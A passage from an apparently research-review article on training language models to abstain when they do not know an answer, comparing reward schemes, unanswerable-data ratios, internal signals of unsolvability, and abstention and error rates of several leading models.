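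KARL's rule also encourages some poor guesses. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and the algorithm samples eight replies, at least one will be correct 57% of the time, and the rule then penalizes abstaining. *REIN* (2026) also rewards abstention only when no sampled answer is correct, and acknowledges that this estimate of what a model knows depends on the number of replies sampled.

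Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, in a version of the task that supplied documents. If the reward is $a$ for abstaining, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds $(1 + a)/2$. The abstention rewards they tried therefore correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
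|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed seven errors for every correct answer lost. The next increase removed more correct answers than errors.

The ternary reward taught Llama to abstain selectively. It abstained on 84.5% of the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly. On school mathematics, which it had not been trained on, it abstained only 2.7% of the time and was slightly more accurate than before. A version that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on "I don't know" labels, in the style of R-Tuning, refused 91.3% of the same problems.

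How often a model abstains can depend heavily on the reward, but rewards can only reinforce abstentions that the model already produces. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Granite 3.3 2B almost never abstained on multiple-choice medical questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5 points, and always abstained when it was +0.3. On open-ended questions, however, reinforcement learning alone failed to reduce confabulation, because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for the algorithm to reinforce it.

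### How much unanswerable data models need

Shi and colleagues kept a reward of 0 for errors but replaced some of their roughly 40,000 training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table shows the results after training with 0% and 10% unanswerable problems.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School mathematics correct | 2023 competition problems correct |
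|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

A share of 1% had little effect on any of the models. The smallest model needed at least 30%. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% in Llama.

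The improvement on factual questions is striking because all the training problems were mathematical. However, like the tests of R-Tuning, that test contained only unanswerable questions, and Shi and colleagues did not check whether the models still answered ordinary factual ones. The tests by Wei and colleagues are better evidence of selective abstention because they included questions the model could answer.

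### Whether the gate survives

Quick learning could mean that a model still had a working gate or that a new one was easy to build. The experiments by Shi and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities because each run began with the original model, so the unanswerable problems prevented the loss of abstention rather than reversing it. To measure recovery, researchers would first have to train a model until it stopped abstaining, then add unanswerable problems and count the steps until abstention returned. If the model relearned abstention faster than an untrained copy learned it, something useful must have remained.

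The instruction-tuned models often reached their highest refusal rates within 50 steps, while the base version of Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. Earlier post-training apparently made abstention easier to learn, perhaps by leaving part of a gate in place, or just by making the models more ready to follow the instruction to reply "I don't know".

After a model learns to guess, its outputs may contain little trace of its earlier tendency to abstain. Before training, Llama abstained more often when Wei and colleagues sampled more replies and took the most common one. After training on correct answers alone, abstention stayed near zero however many replies they sampled. Training therefore changed nearly the whole range of replies, not just the most likely one. The model's activations could still have contained a signal that it no longer used.

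Several studies have found such signals in reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' written reasoning on solvable mathematics problems with their reasoning on versions that lacked necessary information, and identified 102 telltale phrases, such as "impossible to determine".

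Xie and colleagues used the phrases to decide when to stop a model. Every 250 tokens, one of their methods calculates the number of phrases per token so far. It records the highest value reached on each of $n$ solvable problems and sets the limit at the $k$th smallest of these values, where

$$k = \lceil (n + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 problems and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is the 95th smallest value. A new solvable problem of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of triggering a stop. The method worked especially well in mathematics and required no retraining, so the reasoning models' output must already have contained useful expressions of doubt.

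One result suggests that training can damage the signal itself. Ravikumar reports that Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning disrupted the early- and middle-layer representations that govern reliable tool use, while those for general reasoning stayed stable. If representations of missing knowledge deteriorate in the same way, restoring abstention would require more than lowering a threshold. But knowing whether a tool is available may depend on different representations from knowing a fact.

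The most direct test would apply the same probe for unanswerable questions to a single model before and after training that rewards guessing. In the payphone experiment, a probe scored almost the same before and after training, but that training encouraged abstention. The studies of reasoning models show that a signal exists after training, but not how strong it was before. The evidence so far contradicts the prediction that abstention survives unrewarded, at least in models that abstained little to begin with. It favours the mixed account over the learned-capability account for questions with a visible defect, such as a missing quantity. It is less clear how much of the signal remains for facts that a model never learned.

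### Rates in leading models

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, and developers have since released newer ones. One score is the percentage of correct answers, and the other subtracts the percentage of errors from it, so the difference between the two scores is the error rate. The table also shows the effect of a simple check, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. All percentages may be off by about a point because of rounding.

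| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The models differ more in how they handle missing knowledge than their accuracy suggests. On questions it did not answer correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained about half the time, while Gemini 3 Pro almost never did. The consistency check removed 30 points of errors from GPT-5's results, along with 7 points of correct answers. GPT-5 must therefore have been inconsistent on many questions that it still answered.

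Stating a penalty for errors also helped. When Kalai and colleagues told the models that abstaining would earn half credit, correct answers minus errors rose from 2 to 22 points in Grok 4 and from 5 to 18 in GPT-5. But when told that abstaining would earn 75% credit, all four models scored worse than a model that always abstained. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct, so they were too confident for the stated rule.

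We cannot infer any model's internal default from these rates, since networks A and B would produce identical ones. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% because of an instruction, with no change to its weights. A reasoning model may also abstain only after working through several possible answers. Finding the default would require intervening on the models' activations, which only their developers can do.
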